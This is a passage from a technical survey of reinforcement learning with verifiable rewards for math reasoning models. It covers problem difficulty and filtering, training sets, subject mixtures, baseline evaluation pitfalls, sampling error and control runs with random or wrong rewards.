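Very easy problems waste as much computation as very hard ones. Larger groups help less than they appear to in the table, because 32 answers take four times as much computation as 8. At p = 0.01, four groups of 8 contain an average of 0.31 useful groups, compared with 0.28 for one group of 32. Larger groups can still help in other ways, such as giving a steadier average to compare each answer with. In *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), a 7B reasoning model got better results as the group size rose from 4 to 16, but 32 added little and took much longer.

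The formula has to be applied to each problem separately. A model that always solves half of its training problems and never solves the other half has an average success rate of 50% but learns nothing. Lucky guesses can also produce a training signal. A model that guesses on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, so about 90% of its groups of eight answers contain both correct and wrong ones, although there is nothing to learn from them. *Ring-lite* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed multiple-choice and yes/no questions from its training set because they are easy to guess.

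### Easy and hard problems

Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on each of their three sets of about 8,000 problems: easy (GSM8K and level 1 of MATH), medium (levels 1 to 4) and hard (levels 3 to 5). Mistral-7B did worse as the problems got harder and collapsed on the hard set, while Qwen2.5-7B did worse as they got easier, and its answers became shorter on the easy set.

This is roughly what the formula predicts. Before training, Mistral-7B solved only 4.2% of MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-7B already solved 88.2% of GSM8K, so many of its groups on easy problems were probably all correct. But Qwen's result may have a simpler explanation. Most test problems resemble the hard set more than the easy one, so the hard set is better practice for them.

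Harder problems also improved Qwen2.5-7B's math scores in another experiment. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 training problems in six subjects. They trained the base model for 200 steps on either all their math problems or a filtered set of mostly hard ones. The model trained on the filtered set scored 78.6 on MATH-500, compared with 75.8 for the full set, and 21.7 on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8. But it scored 73.1 instead of 82.3 on HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, after a sudden drop about halfway through the run. Each figure is the best score within the 200 steps, which overstates the performance of both runs.

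### Filtering by success rate

To build the filtered set, Cheng and colleagues had a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one, a 30B Qwen3 model, attempt every problem 16 times. They dropped a problem if the weak model solved it at least 15 times or the strong model never did. They also dropped it if the weak model did better than the strong one, which often meant the reference answer was wrong. The researchers suspect that the weak model had memorized some of these faulty answers during its earlier training.

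Math problems that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time were also dropped unless it solved them at least 7 more times than the weak model, out of 16 attempts each. For example, a problem that the weak model solved 12 times and the strong model 16 times was dropped, while one with 2 and 14 successes was kept. The whole procedure cut the number of math problems from 118,200 to 54,400.

Both of those models are Qwen models, so the filter measures what is difficult for Qwen. Chaabane and colleagues instead used the model they were about to train, with eight attempts per problem. They removed every problem it always solved. They also removed many it never solved, specifically those where at least four attempts gave the same answer, presumably because such agreement suggests that the reference answer is wrong.

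Runwal and colleagues used a stricter filter. From a pool of 294,000 math problems, they kept the roughly 19,000 that their mid-trained Granite model solved exactly once in 16 attempts. If the true success rate is 1 in 16, a group of eight attempts gives a signal 40% of the time. But 16 attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A problem with a success rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing the filter, and one with a rate of 20% has an 11% chance. The selected problems therefore probably vary in difficulty much more than the filter implies.

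A problem's difficulty for the model also changes during training. Chaabane and colleagues found that after training on math, their model could solve many programming problems that it previously could not. A filter applied once at the start gradually goes out of date, which is one reason to use dynamic sampling as well. Their version saved surplus groups for later batches, which cut generation calls by about 30%. This was more stable than letting the batch shrink or filling it with copies of the useful groups.

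Training can also begin with easy problems and move on to harder ones. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can One Domain Help Others?* with Knights and Knaves, puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. Qwen2.5-7B reached 94.3% when it trained on all difficulties together and 97.3% when it started with three-part puzzles and worked up to eight-part ones. It reached 99.7% when the researchers also reset the optimizer and updated the reference model for the KL penalty at each new level. Math problems are harder to order by difficulty because no single number determines it.

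### Training on a single problem

The number of different problems can matter little. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled every batch with copies of one problem about the wind pressure on a sail. The problem's reference answer is 12.8, although the exact value is closer to 12.7. Training on it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0 to 79.2, compared with 78.6 after training on 1,209 problems. Training on the larger set gave a somewhat better average over six math tests, 42.8 against 40.2.

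The model soon solved the problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising. This may be because, by the formula, a 99% success rate with 128 copies of the problem per step and eight answers to each still leaves about ten groups per step with at least one mistake.

The result is less useful as a training method than it looks. To find the problem, the researchers first trained on all 1,209 problems and looked for those on which the model's success rate had varied most. However, most other single problems they tried also helped. The starting score of 51.0 is also low. Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6 for the same base model with a different setup, so part of the gain probably comes from the model learning to present its answers properly.

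One-example training works much less well outside the Qwen family. It raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 only from 40.8 to 45.8, although training on the 1,209 problems did no better, reaching 43.2. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) later tried one-example training on several Llama and OLMo models in *Spurious Rewards* and found little or no gain in most cases. A single problem seems to be enough only when the model already has the ability and needs just a little training to use it. A weaker model probably needs a wider range of problems, and ones it can sometimes solve.

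Large training sets don't guarantee high scores either. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on all of Guru, including its 54,400 math problems, and reached 17.5 on AIME 2024. Zeng and colleagues had reached 15.6 with about 8,000 problems. With the 32B model, Cheng and colleagues reached 34.9 and Zeng and colleagues reached 27.2. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which concentrates on math, reached 47.5 with the same 32B base model. The projects also differ in batch size, length limit and number of steps, so the size of the training set explains only part of these differences.

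### The open problem sets

The GSM8K and MATH training sets are small by current standards but still common because they are clean and easy to check. Most newer sets draw on competitions. DeepScaleR, for example, combines past AIME and AMC problems with other collections, and leaves out near-duplicates and problems whose answers a program can't check. DAPO's set comes from competition websites and has only whole-number answers.

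Big-Math (Albalak and colleagues, 2025) is much larger. It contains problems from existing collections that have one checkable answer, including about 47,000 multiple-choice questions rewritten as open-ended ones. It also lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each problem, which helps anyone training Llama. DeepMath-103K (He and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on hard problems, many from online math discussions. It includes only problems where three solutions by DeepSeek-R1 agreed on the answer, and excludes problems that overlap with common benchmarks.

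| Training set | Math problems | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,473 | Grade-school word problems |
| MATH | 7,500 | US high-school competitions |
| DAPO | 17,000 | Competition websites |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | AIME, AMC and other competitions |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 | Online discussions and existing collections |
| Skywork-OR1 | 105,000 | Existing collections |
| Big-Math | over 250,000 | Existing collections |

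These sizes can't be added up, because the sets overlap heavily. When Cheng and colleagues combined Skywork-OR1, DAPO and DeepScaleR, they had about 162,000 problems and removed 27% of them as duplicates. They counted a question as a duplicate only if its full text appeared inside another question, so reworded copies stayed in. The *Ring-lite* team started from Big-Math, DeepScaleR, DAPO, DeepMath-103K and other sources, added problems from online forums and school exams, and kept about 73,000 after filtering.

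### Comparing mixtures of subjects

RLVR has mixed subjects from the start. Lambert and colleagues trained the two smaller Tülu 3 models on 7,473 GSM8K problems, 7,500 MATH problems and 14,973 instruction-following prompts. They trained the 405B model on MATH alone, but it differs from the smaller models in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of the mixture.

A fair comparison of mixtures is hard to design. If one run trains only on math and another trains for the same number of steps on equal parts math and code, the mixed run trains on half as much math, which favours math-only training. Matching the amount of math instead gives the mixed run twice as many steps, which favours the mixture.

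Five projects have made comparisons of this kind. Li and colleagues combined math with code and logic puzzles, and Cheng and colleagues combined it with code, science, logic, tables and predicting how programs behave. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added 35 kinds of computer-generated logic tasks, including Sudoku and ciphers. *Ring-lite* and *Falcon-H1R* mixed math with code, starting from models already trained on long worked solutions.

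| Project | Starting model | Math test | Math only | Mixed | Amount of math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Average of MATH-500, AIME 2024 and Countdown | 47.5 | 49.7 with puzzles, 47.2 with code, 49.8 with both | Same 20,000 problems |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B base | MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 | – | About equal or better | Same 3,000 problems |
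| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Average of MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC23 | – | About equal with logic | About half in the mixed run |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | AIME 2024 | 34.5 (math and code) | 35.8 with logic added | Less in the run with logic |
| *Ring-lite* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 / 2025 | 59.6 / 44.2 | 58.4 / 43.8 | Not stated |
| *Ring-lite* | Ring-distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 / 2025 | 66.8 / 57.6 | 62.9 / 54.2 | Not stated |
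| *Ring-lite* | Ring-lite (16.8B) | AIME 2024 / 2025 | 78.5 / 67.6 | 76.8 / 66.6 | Not stated |
| Chaabane and colleagues | Falcon-H1R-7B, fine-tuned | AIME 2025 | 83.1 | 79.7 | Not stated |

### Mixtures for base models

Training the Qwen2.5 base models on other subjects did little harm to their math and may have helped slightly, though the evidence that it helped is weak. Li and colleagues' average includes the number game Countdown, which can dominate the result. A model trained only on Countdown averaged 52.4, compared with 29.8 for one trained only on DeepScaleR problems, even though the DeepScaleR model scored higher on MATH-500 (76.0 to 67.2). Solving two more AIME problems could also account for the whole 2.2-point advantage from adding puzzles. The study lists one puzzle-trained model's AIME 2024 score as both 20.0 and 10.0, with the same prompt and identical scores on every other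 test.

The mixed runs also involved more training. Li and colleagues used the same settings, including 12 passes through the data, whenever the mixture included math. Adding puzzles to the 20,000 math problems therefore made the run about 39% longer, and adding both puzzles and code roughly doubled its length.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison had a similar imbalance. They trained on 3,000 math problems alone, or on the same problems with 3,000 from each of five other subjects. Every run continued until its accuracy levelled off, so the math-only run should not have stopped too early. But they chose the checkpoint with the best average over 13 tests, most of them in subjects other than math. That puts the math-only run at a disadvantage, because a different checkpoint may have been better at math.

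The 7B experiment by Liu and colleagues is the most favourable to mixing subjects. They trained the model on 17,000 math problems, with and without about 17,000 logic tasks, for the same number of steps. The mixed run used about half as much math but did about as well on the math tests, and it scored nearly 10 points higher on a logic benchmark. With the 32B model, adding logic to a mixture of math and code reduced math's share of the problems from 80% to 57%. The AIME 2024 score rose by 1.3 points, too small a change to mean much on a 30-problem test.

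Other subjects can replace some of the math partly because much of what a base model first learns is not specific to math. Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on logic tasks alone, some of which involve arithmetic, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 68.6 to 82.0. Zeng and colleagues had reached 82.4 by training the same base model only on math problems. On AIME 2024, however, the logic model averaged 19.6 and the math model 27.2, which suggests that hard math problems still require practice on math.

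Cheng and colleagues also found that training on other subjects improved MATH-500 and AMC scores much more than AIME scores. The effect also depends on the model's earlier training. When Li and colleagues trained on code alone, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 56.4 to 50.8 on MATH-500, while the instruct version rose from 69.0 to 72.0. They think the base model had picked up the rigid format of the programming tasks, which made its math answers harder to extract.

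### Mixtures for models that already reason well

With stronger starting models, mixing math and code problems lowered the math scores. *Ring-lite* tested three models that had already learned from long solutions. Math-only training beat the mixture on both AIME exams for every model, by 0.4 to 3.9 points. Some of these gaps are small, but the direction is consistent across all six comparisons, and each score is an average over 32 answers per problem.

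Chaabane and colleagues found a larger difference. Their model scored 79.6 on AIME 2025 before reinforcement learning, 83.1 after math-only training, and 79.7 after training on the mixture. Math-only training even gave a higher score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test (68.6 versus 67.1). Both runs continued until they stopped improving, so too little math training does not obviously explain the mixed run's lower scores. However, they report the best result from each run on a 30-problem exam, so chance may account for some of the gap.

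None of these five projects ran the same mixture on both base models and models that already reason well, so their results don't establish that mixing subjects helps the first kind and hurts the second. The projects also differ in their problems and in how much math each run included. The models that did worse with mixing were all trained with code as the second subject, while the clearest benefits for base models came from puzzles and logic. The starting model could still explain the results, because a base model may learn to follow the format and work step by step from almost any subject, whereas a model that already scores 80 on the AIME may need difficult math.

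Training on one subject after another avoids some of the loss. The *Ring-lite* team trained on math first, then on code and science. In their first comparison, this order scored 77.2 on AIME 2024 and 65.7 on AIME 2025, compared with 76.2 and 64.1 when they mixed all subjects from the start. With twice as much code and science data, the gap widened, with scores of 78.5 and 67.7 for separate stages and 75.9 and 65.3 for mixing. The higher scores roughly match what the model reached with math alone, so the later stage seems to have preserved its math ability without adding to it. Falcon-H1R scored 82.1 on AIME 2025 when code training followed math, slightly below the 83.1 from math alone. Its developers released the math-only version because it averaged higher on a wider set of tests.

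Developers can also train a separate expert model for each subject and then combine the experts. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a method in which the combined model writes its own answers and the expert in that subject gives feedback on every token. Ordinary RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer, so this method changes the training signal as well as the mixture. A better math score could therefore come from the feedback on each token rather than from training the subjects separately.

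The stronger reason to mix subjects is that the model does better outside math. When Li and colleagues trained on math and puzzles, the average score on two programming tests fell from 67.5 to 44.9, and adding code to the mixture prevented most of the drop. The 7B model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects scored 82.6 on HumanEval, compared with 58.1 for the math-trained model of Zeng and colleagues. Developers therefore have good reason to add code if they want a generally useful model, but little reason if they want only a high AIME score.

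### PRISM and the evidence on Llama

Runwal and colleagues found that the mixture of subjects mattered much less during reinforcement learning than during mid-training. They ran reinforcement learning on three mid-trained models, using math and code problems with or without science problems. Adding about 17,000 science problems to the 19,000 math and 7,000 code problems reduced math's share from 73% to 44%. Each cell below gives the score without science in the reinforcement learning, then the score with it.

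| Model | Mid-training | Six-benchmark average | Math average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math, code | 25.9 → 26.4 | 42.6 → 42.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math, code, science | 28.8 → 29.7 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Math, code | 36.2 → 36.0 | 53.2 → 52.2 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Math, code, science | 41.8 → 40.2 | 52.0 → 51.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Math, code | 31.5 → 30.8 | 48.6 → 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | Math, code, science | 35.1 → 35.1 | 48.3 → 48.1 |

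The overall average always changed by less than 2 points, and the math average fell by at most about 1 point. Even the science scores barely changed. Adding science problems changed Llama's score on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, by about 2 points and had smaller effects, in both directions, on the other two models. When the team used equal numbers of math, code and science problems, the math and code gains were about the same as before.

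These results agree better with the small effects seen on the Qwen base models than with Falcon-H1R's loss of 3.4 points. But they don't contradict *Falcon-H1R* or *Ring-lite*, because every mixture in *PRISM* included code. Runwal and colleagues varied the amount of science and never tested math alone. Each score also comes from the best checkpoint of its run, which could hide small differences between the mixtures.

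PRISM is also the only one of these comparisons that includes Llama, and its Llama had already been through mid-training. The other five projects used Qwen models or their developers' own models. The difficulty experiments with Mistral-7B suggest that a weak base model needs easier problems, and Llama-3.1-8B without mid-training probably does too. It is unknown whether adding code or logic puzzles would help it with math, because none of these teams compared training on a mixture to training on math alone for any Llama model.

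## Measuring the gain against a fair baseline

The gain from RLVR is the difference between a model's scores before and after RL, and the score before RL is often the less reliable of the two. For example, Zeng and colleagues measured a MATH-500 score of 23.0 for Llama-3.1-8B after zero RL, but the scores four teams have published for the model before RL range from 1.6 to 20.8. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, got the lowest score when they gave the model only the text of each question.

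| Measured by | Test conditions | Untrained score | Implied gain to 23.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Question only, greedy decoding | 1.6 | 21.4 |
| Runwal and colleagues | Average of 64 sampled answers | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | "Let's think step by step", greedy decoding | 13.6 | 9.4 |
| Wang and colleagues (OctoThinker) | Four worked examples in the prompt | 20.8 | 2.2 |

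The published gain is 9.4 points, but it is only about 2 when measured from the baseline of Wang and colleagues. Four worked examples therefore raised this model's score nearly as much as the whole training run did. The model scored 21.4 on the full MATH test with four examples, so their baseline was not a fluke of the 500-problem sample.

The GSM8K gain holds up much better. Zeng and colleagues measured 39.7 before training and 79.2 after. With eight worked examples, the untrained model scored 55.1, and the gain over that baseline is still 24 points.

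These comparisons are rough, because the evaluations differ in more than the prompt. Zeng and colleagues gave the trained model no worked examples and sampled its answers at random, which may have lowered its score. The teams also used different evaluation programs. A cleaner experiment would test both models with and without the examples.

There are two reasonable ways to report the gain. Comparing the trained and untrained models under the same prompt shows what training changed. Claims about better reasoning need a comparison with the untrained model under its best prompt, which shows what training added beyond what a user could get through prompting alone.

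### Prompts and chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text and markers placed around a message to show an instruct model who is speaking and where its reply should begin. Base models have had little or no training on such templates. Wu and colleagues tested several models on MATH-500 with and without each model's official template, using greedy decoding.

| Model | Without template | With template |
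|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 72.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 |

The template lowered the two base models' scores by 22 and 28 points but made little difference to the Qwen instruct models. If a team trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the template and takes 50.6 as its baseline, it could have got about the first 20 points of its gain by deleting the template. Wu and colleagues concluded that most of the gain in their own runs was of this kind, since the trained model's accuracy levelled off near 72.2, the base model's score without a template.

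Other runs went further. Zeng and colleagues reached 80.2 with the same model, which is 8 points above 72.2, though only half of the 16.6-point gain over their own baseline. (MATH-500 is also a doubtful test for Qwen, which may have seen the problems before.)

Leaving out the template is not always better, however. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no official template, scored 1.6 when given only the question. Worked examples show a base model like this what kind of response to give, and perhaps how to set out a solution.

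### Other settings that change the score

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine reasoning models with 1.5B or 7B parameters on AIME 2024, AMC23 and MATH-500, changing one setting at a time. One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own unadjusted probabilities. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 changed some models' accuracy by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave the best scores but made them less stable. The published evaluations they surveyed used temperatures from 0 to 0.7.

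Using the same temperature for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-0.5B models trained at a high temperature also needed a high temperature in testing, because greedy decoding made them repeat themselves. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best setting for each model and using it on every benchmark. Ideally, a team would choose that setting using problems outside the test.

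Answer-length limits in the survey ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. A tight limit overstates the gain if training shortened the model's answers and understates it if training made them longer.

The evaluation program also affects scores, because each one writes prompts and extracts answers differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two models on AIME 2024 with two popular programs, using three runs each. One model scored 26.6 with both programs. The other, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other, although three runs of a 30-problem exam are too few to rule out chance.

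Identical tests on five computing clusters gave AIME averages that differed by up to 8 points for a 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model. Even on five identical clusters, averages of ten runs would typically spread over 4 or 5 points because these models vary so much from run to run, so hardware probably explains only part of the difference.

Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark scores can inflate the trained model's result without changing the baseline. In their fine-tuning experiment with Mistral-Small-24B, Zeng and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average within 100 iterations. The scores for the run without fine-tuning are identical to those in their main results, so they seem to have chosen the checkpoint there in the same way. They tested the models every five steps, so they had 20 checkpoints to choose from. If all 20 were equally good and each average had an independent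 random error of 1 point, the best one would look nearly 2 points better than it was. A team can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on separate problems.

### An audit of published baselines

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) audited seven widely shared papers. The seven included three papers on rewarding a model's confidence in its own answers, the study of training on a single problem, and *Spurious Rewards*. The auditors compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score that Qwen's developers had published or that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured.

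Most of the papers used baselines well below those reference scores, which made the size of the real gain unclear. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test. The baselines were probably low because of the settings described above, such as the wrong prompt format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature or a shorter token limit.

The single-problem study reported a gain of 28.2 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That gain shrinks to 14.9 points with the baseline of 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, and to 7.0 points with the 72.2% that Wu and colleagues measured without a template. The trained model still beats all of these baselines, but the higher ones remove up to three quarters of the reported gain. *Spurious Rewards* reported a gain of 28.8 points for the same model with correct rewards, which would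 be impossible from a baseline of 72.2% because the score would reach 101%.

One limit of the audit is that Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers instead of rerunning the models. Some of Qwen's official scores were obtained with worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models may have had none. The auditors accept that this is not entirely fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples. Their argument seems right for judging that claim, but the comparison doesn't show how much the training changed the model. The audit is also not fully independent of *A Sober Look*, because Prabhu worked on both.

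### Sampling error

Even a perfectly fair test has random error. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n problems, the standard error of its score on a single run is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a model with 20% accuracy on the 30 problems of an AIME, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30) = 0.073, or about 7 points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the true value, so this model could score anywhere from about 5% to 35%. For a model with 75% accuracy on MATH-500, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or about 2 points.

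A gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the errors of both. If those errors are independent, the gain's standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single score, or 10 points in the AIME example. Llama's 2.2-point gain over the baseline with worked examples is smaller than its standard error of 2.6 points.

Averaging over many answers reduces the error that comes from luck in the model's answers, but not the error from luck in the choice of problems. A model that always solves 6 of the 30 problems and never solves the other 24 will score 20% on every run, so extra runs don't improve the estimate of how it would do on another exam. If the model instead has a 20% chance of solving each problem, all the variation comes from its answers, and averaging 32 runs cuts the standard error from 7.3 points to 1.3.

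Real models are somewhere in between. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a small Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it ten times on AIME 2024, and its scores averaged 28.7 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. At that accuracy, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3, so roughly a third of the variance comes from the model's answers and the rest from the choice of problems. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error from the answers to 1.5 points but only lowers the total to about 6.9.

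The choice of problems matters less when two models are tested on the same exam, because both get the same easy and hard questions. Averaging over many answers can then show fairly precisely which model does better on those 30 problems. The average is much weaker evidence of which model is better at competition math in general, and measuring that would take more exams.

Averaging also doesn't correct for a bad template or a short token limit, since these affect every evaluation run. It doesn't show whether a second training run would end with the same score, either. The random seeds in *A Sober Look* change only the sampled answers. Measuring variation between training runs would require training the model several times, which few of these projects have done.

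Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as the AIME. They ran each model 20 times and found that the choice of seed alone could change AIME 2024 scores by as much as 15 points.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models on one type of rented machine, with settings tuned for each model. They averaged ten runs for the AIME and three for MATH-500. The table shows some of their results for models built on two Qwen base models. Oat-Zero was trained with Dr. GRPO.

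| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| – after zero RL by Zeng and colleagues | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| – Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| – Qwen's own instruct version | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 64.6 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| – after zero RL by Zeng and colleagues | 77.9 | 14.0 | 4.3 |
| – Open-Reasoner-Zero | 83.9 | 19.7 | 15.7 |
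| – Qwen's own instruct version | 77.1 | 12.3 | 7.3 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the MATH-500 scores of both base models. The AIME results are less consistent. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Zeng and colleagues reported a rise from 8.6 to 24.0 on AIME 2024, while the retest found a rise from 20.7 to 22.7. The trained model's scores are similar in both tests, so almost all of the difference in the gain comes from the baseline. For the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, the retest reproduced most of the reported gain.

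Gains were often larger on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. Leaked problems could also contribute to the difference.

A standard procedure can still mismeasure a particular model. In the retest, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3 on MATH-500 before zero RL and 12.0 after, compared with 29.6 and 59.0 in the original study. Zeng and colleagues had trained and tested this model with a very simple prompt because it followed instructions poorly. The retest probably used a prompt that did not suit the model, in which case 12.0 is a poor measure of what it learned.

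The other large group in the retest started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long chains of thought and scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 in *A Sober Look*. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested some of the same models, averaging scores over 32 answers per problem.

| Model | Originally reported | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
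|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Both teams found that Open-RS3 scored 16 or 17 points lower than reported, which leaves almost no gain over the starting model. DeepScaleR still had a substantial gain, and Hochlehnert and colleagues consider it the only model in this group with robust improvements across benchmarks.

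Their verdict on some of the others may be too harsh. They found no significant improvement for STILL-3, and point out that the gains in this group fall within the range of the starting model's individual runs. But an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. By their own figures, STILL-3's 6.0-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably real for that exam. Its 1.7-point gain on AIME 2025 could easily be due to chance.

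Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that supervised fine-tuning gives more dependable gains than reinforcement learning. Their comparison of the two methods isn't controlled, because the fine-tuned models learned from the solutions of stronger models, while the models trained with RLVR had to find their own. The result is still useful to someone who wants a good small model and has access to such solutions.

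### Unequal numbers of attempts

Tu and colleagues retested seven models on AIME 2024. Six scored 1.3 to 15.8 points lower than originally reported, and DAPO's 32B model scored slightly higher, at 51.6 instead of 50.0. On AMC23, both models in their comparison scored higher than reported. They warn that some of the original scores came from different measures or settings, so they present the differences as evidence of how sensitive the scores are. A lower score for a trained model doesn't show that the gain was smaller unless someone retests the untrained model in the same way.

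Tu and colleagues are particularly concerned about comparisons that give the two models unequal numbers of attempts. Comparing the trained model's pass@8 with the untrained model's pass@1 could show a large gain even if training had changed nothing. They want researchers to plot accuracy against the number of attempts for both models, with at least three seeds.

A score can also rise because a model attempts more questions. In a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both attempted, 34.6% against 27.5%, so attempting more was not the whole explanation. The usual math benchmarks give 0 for either a wrong answer or no answer, so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Tu and colleagues still regard RLVR as effective but would treat claims of better reasoning as provisional until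 researchers have checked for such effects and for leaked problems.

### A checklist for reading a results table

- Look for other published scores for the untrained model, especially with worked examples or a different template. Recalculate the gain from the highest credible one.
- Check that both models had the same token limit, the same answer checker and the same number of attempts, with a prompt and temperature that suited each.
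- Treat an AIME gain of less than about 14 points as possible noise if it comes from single runs. That is two standard errors when each model's scores vary by about 5 points between runs.
- Find out how the team chose the checkpoint, and whether it used the test scores to do so.
- See whether the gain appears on a larger benchmark, and on an exam newer than the model.
- Compare the result with the developer's own instruct model as well as the base model.
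- Give more weight to results whose authors have released the prompts, the model's answers and the trained weights, since others can check them.

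## Control runs with random and wrong rewards

A fair baseline shows how much a score rose during training, but not whether rewarding correct answers caused the rise. Training can also raise a score by making a model more consistent, stopping it from repeating itself, or getting it to lay out its work in one format. Researchers can check for this by repeating the run with a reward unrelated to correctness and keeping everything else the same. If the score rises about as much in this control run, the verifier contributed little.

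In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on problems from DeepScaleR. The model scored 49.4 on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | A response earns 1 if | MATH-500 after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | its answer matches the reference | 78.5 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 76.5 | 27.1 |
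| Wrong answer | its answer matches a majority answer that is known to be wrong | 73.5 | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 70.8 | 21.4 |
| Answer box | it contains an answer box with something in it | 63.2 | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers, but they took longer to do so than the other rewards.

Only the random reward is uninformative. Many of the majority answers are right, and the answer-box reward encourages the model to finish its responses. Even the wrong answers carry some information, because they are mistakes the model often makes. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of them are close to the correct answer and so reward mostly sound work. A response must also end in a readable answer to match one of them.

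Rewarding correct answers mattered more on harder and newer problems. It raised the AIME 2024 score by 15.3 points, while the random, wrong-answer and answer-box rewards each raised it by about 10. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in the study, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues think this is because the newer questions are less like the text Qwen was trained on. The main rival explanation is that test problems leaked into that text.

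### Llama, OLMo and the general Qwen models

Results were very different outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0 on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points when rewarded for correct answers, but essentially nothing with any other reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8 and gained about 7 points when rewarded for correct answers or for matching the majority vote, while the uninformative rewards lowered its score.

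The gain on OLMo2-7B depended on checking the answers. It can't have come only from learning to present them properly, because the answer-box reward didn't help.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Models already trained with reinforcement learning, including Qwen's own instruct versions and Tülu 3 8B, barely improved with almost every reward, even one for correct answers. Control runs on such models are not very useful because there is little gain to explain.

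### Why random rewards ought to do nothing

When GRPO is trained with random rewards, the average advantage of any answer is zero, whether or not the answer is correct. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and a coin toss makes every response equally likely to end up above or below that mean. If most of a good model's answers are correct, then most of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the penalized ones. The high share of correct answers therefore does not explain why random rewards work.

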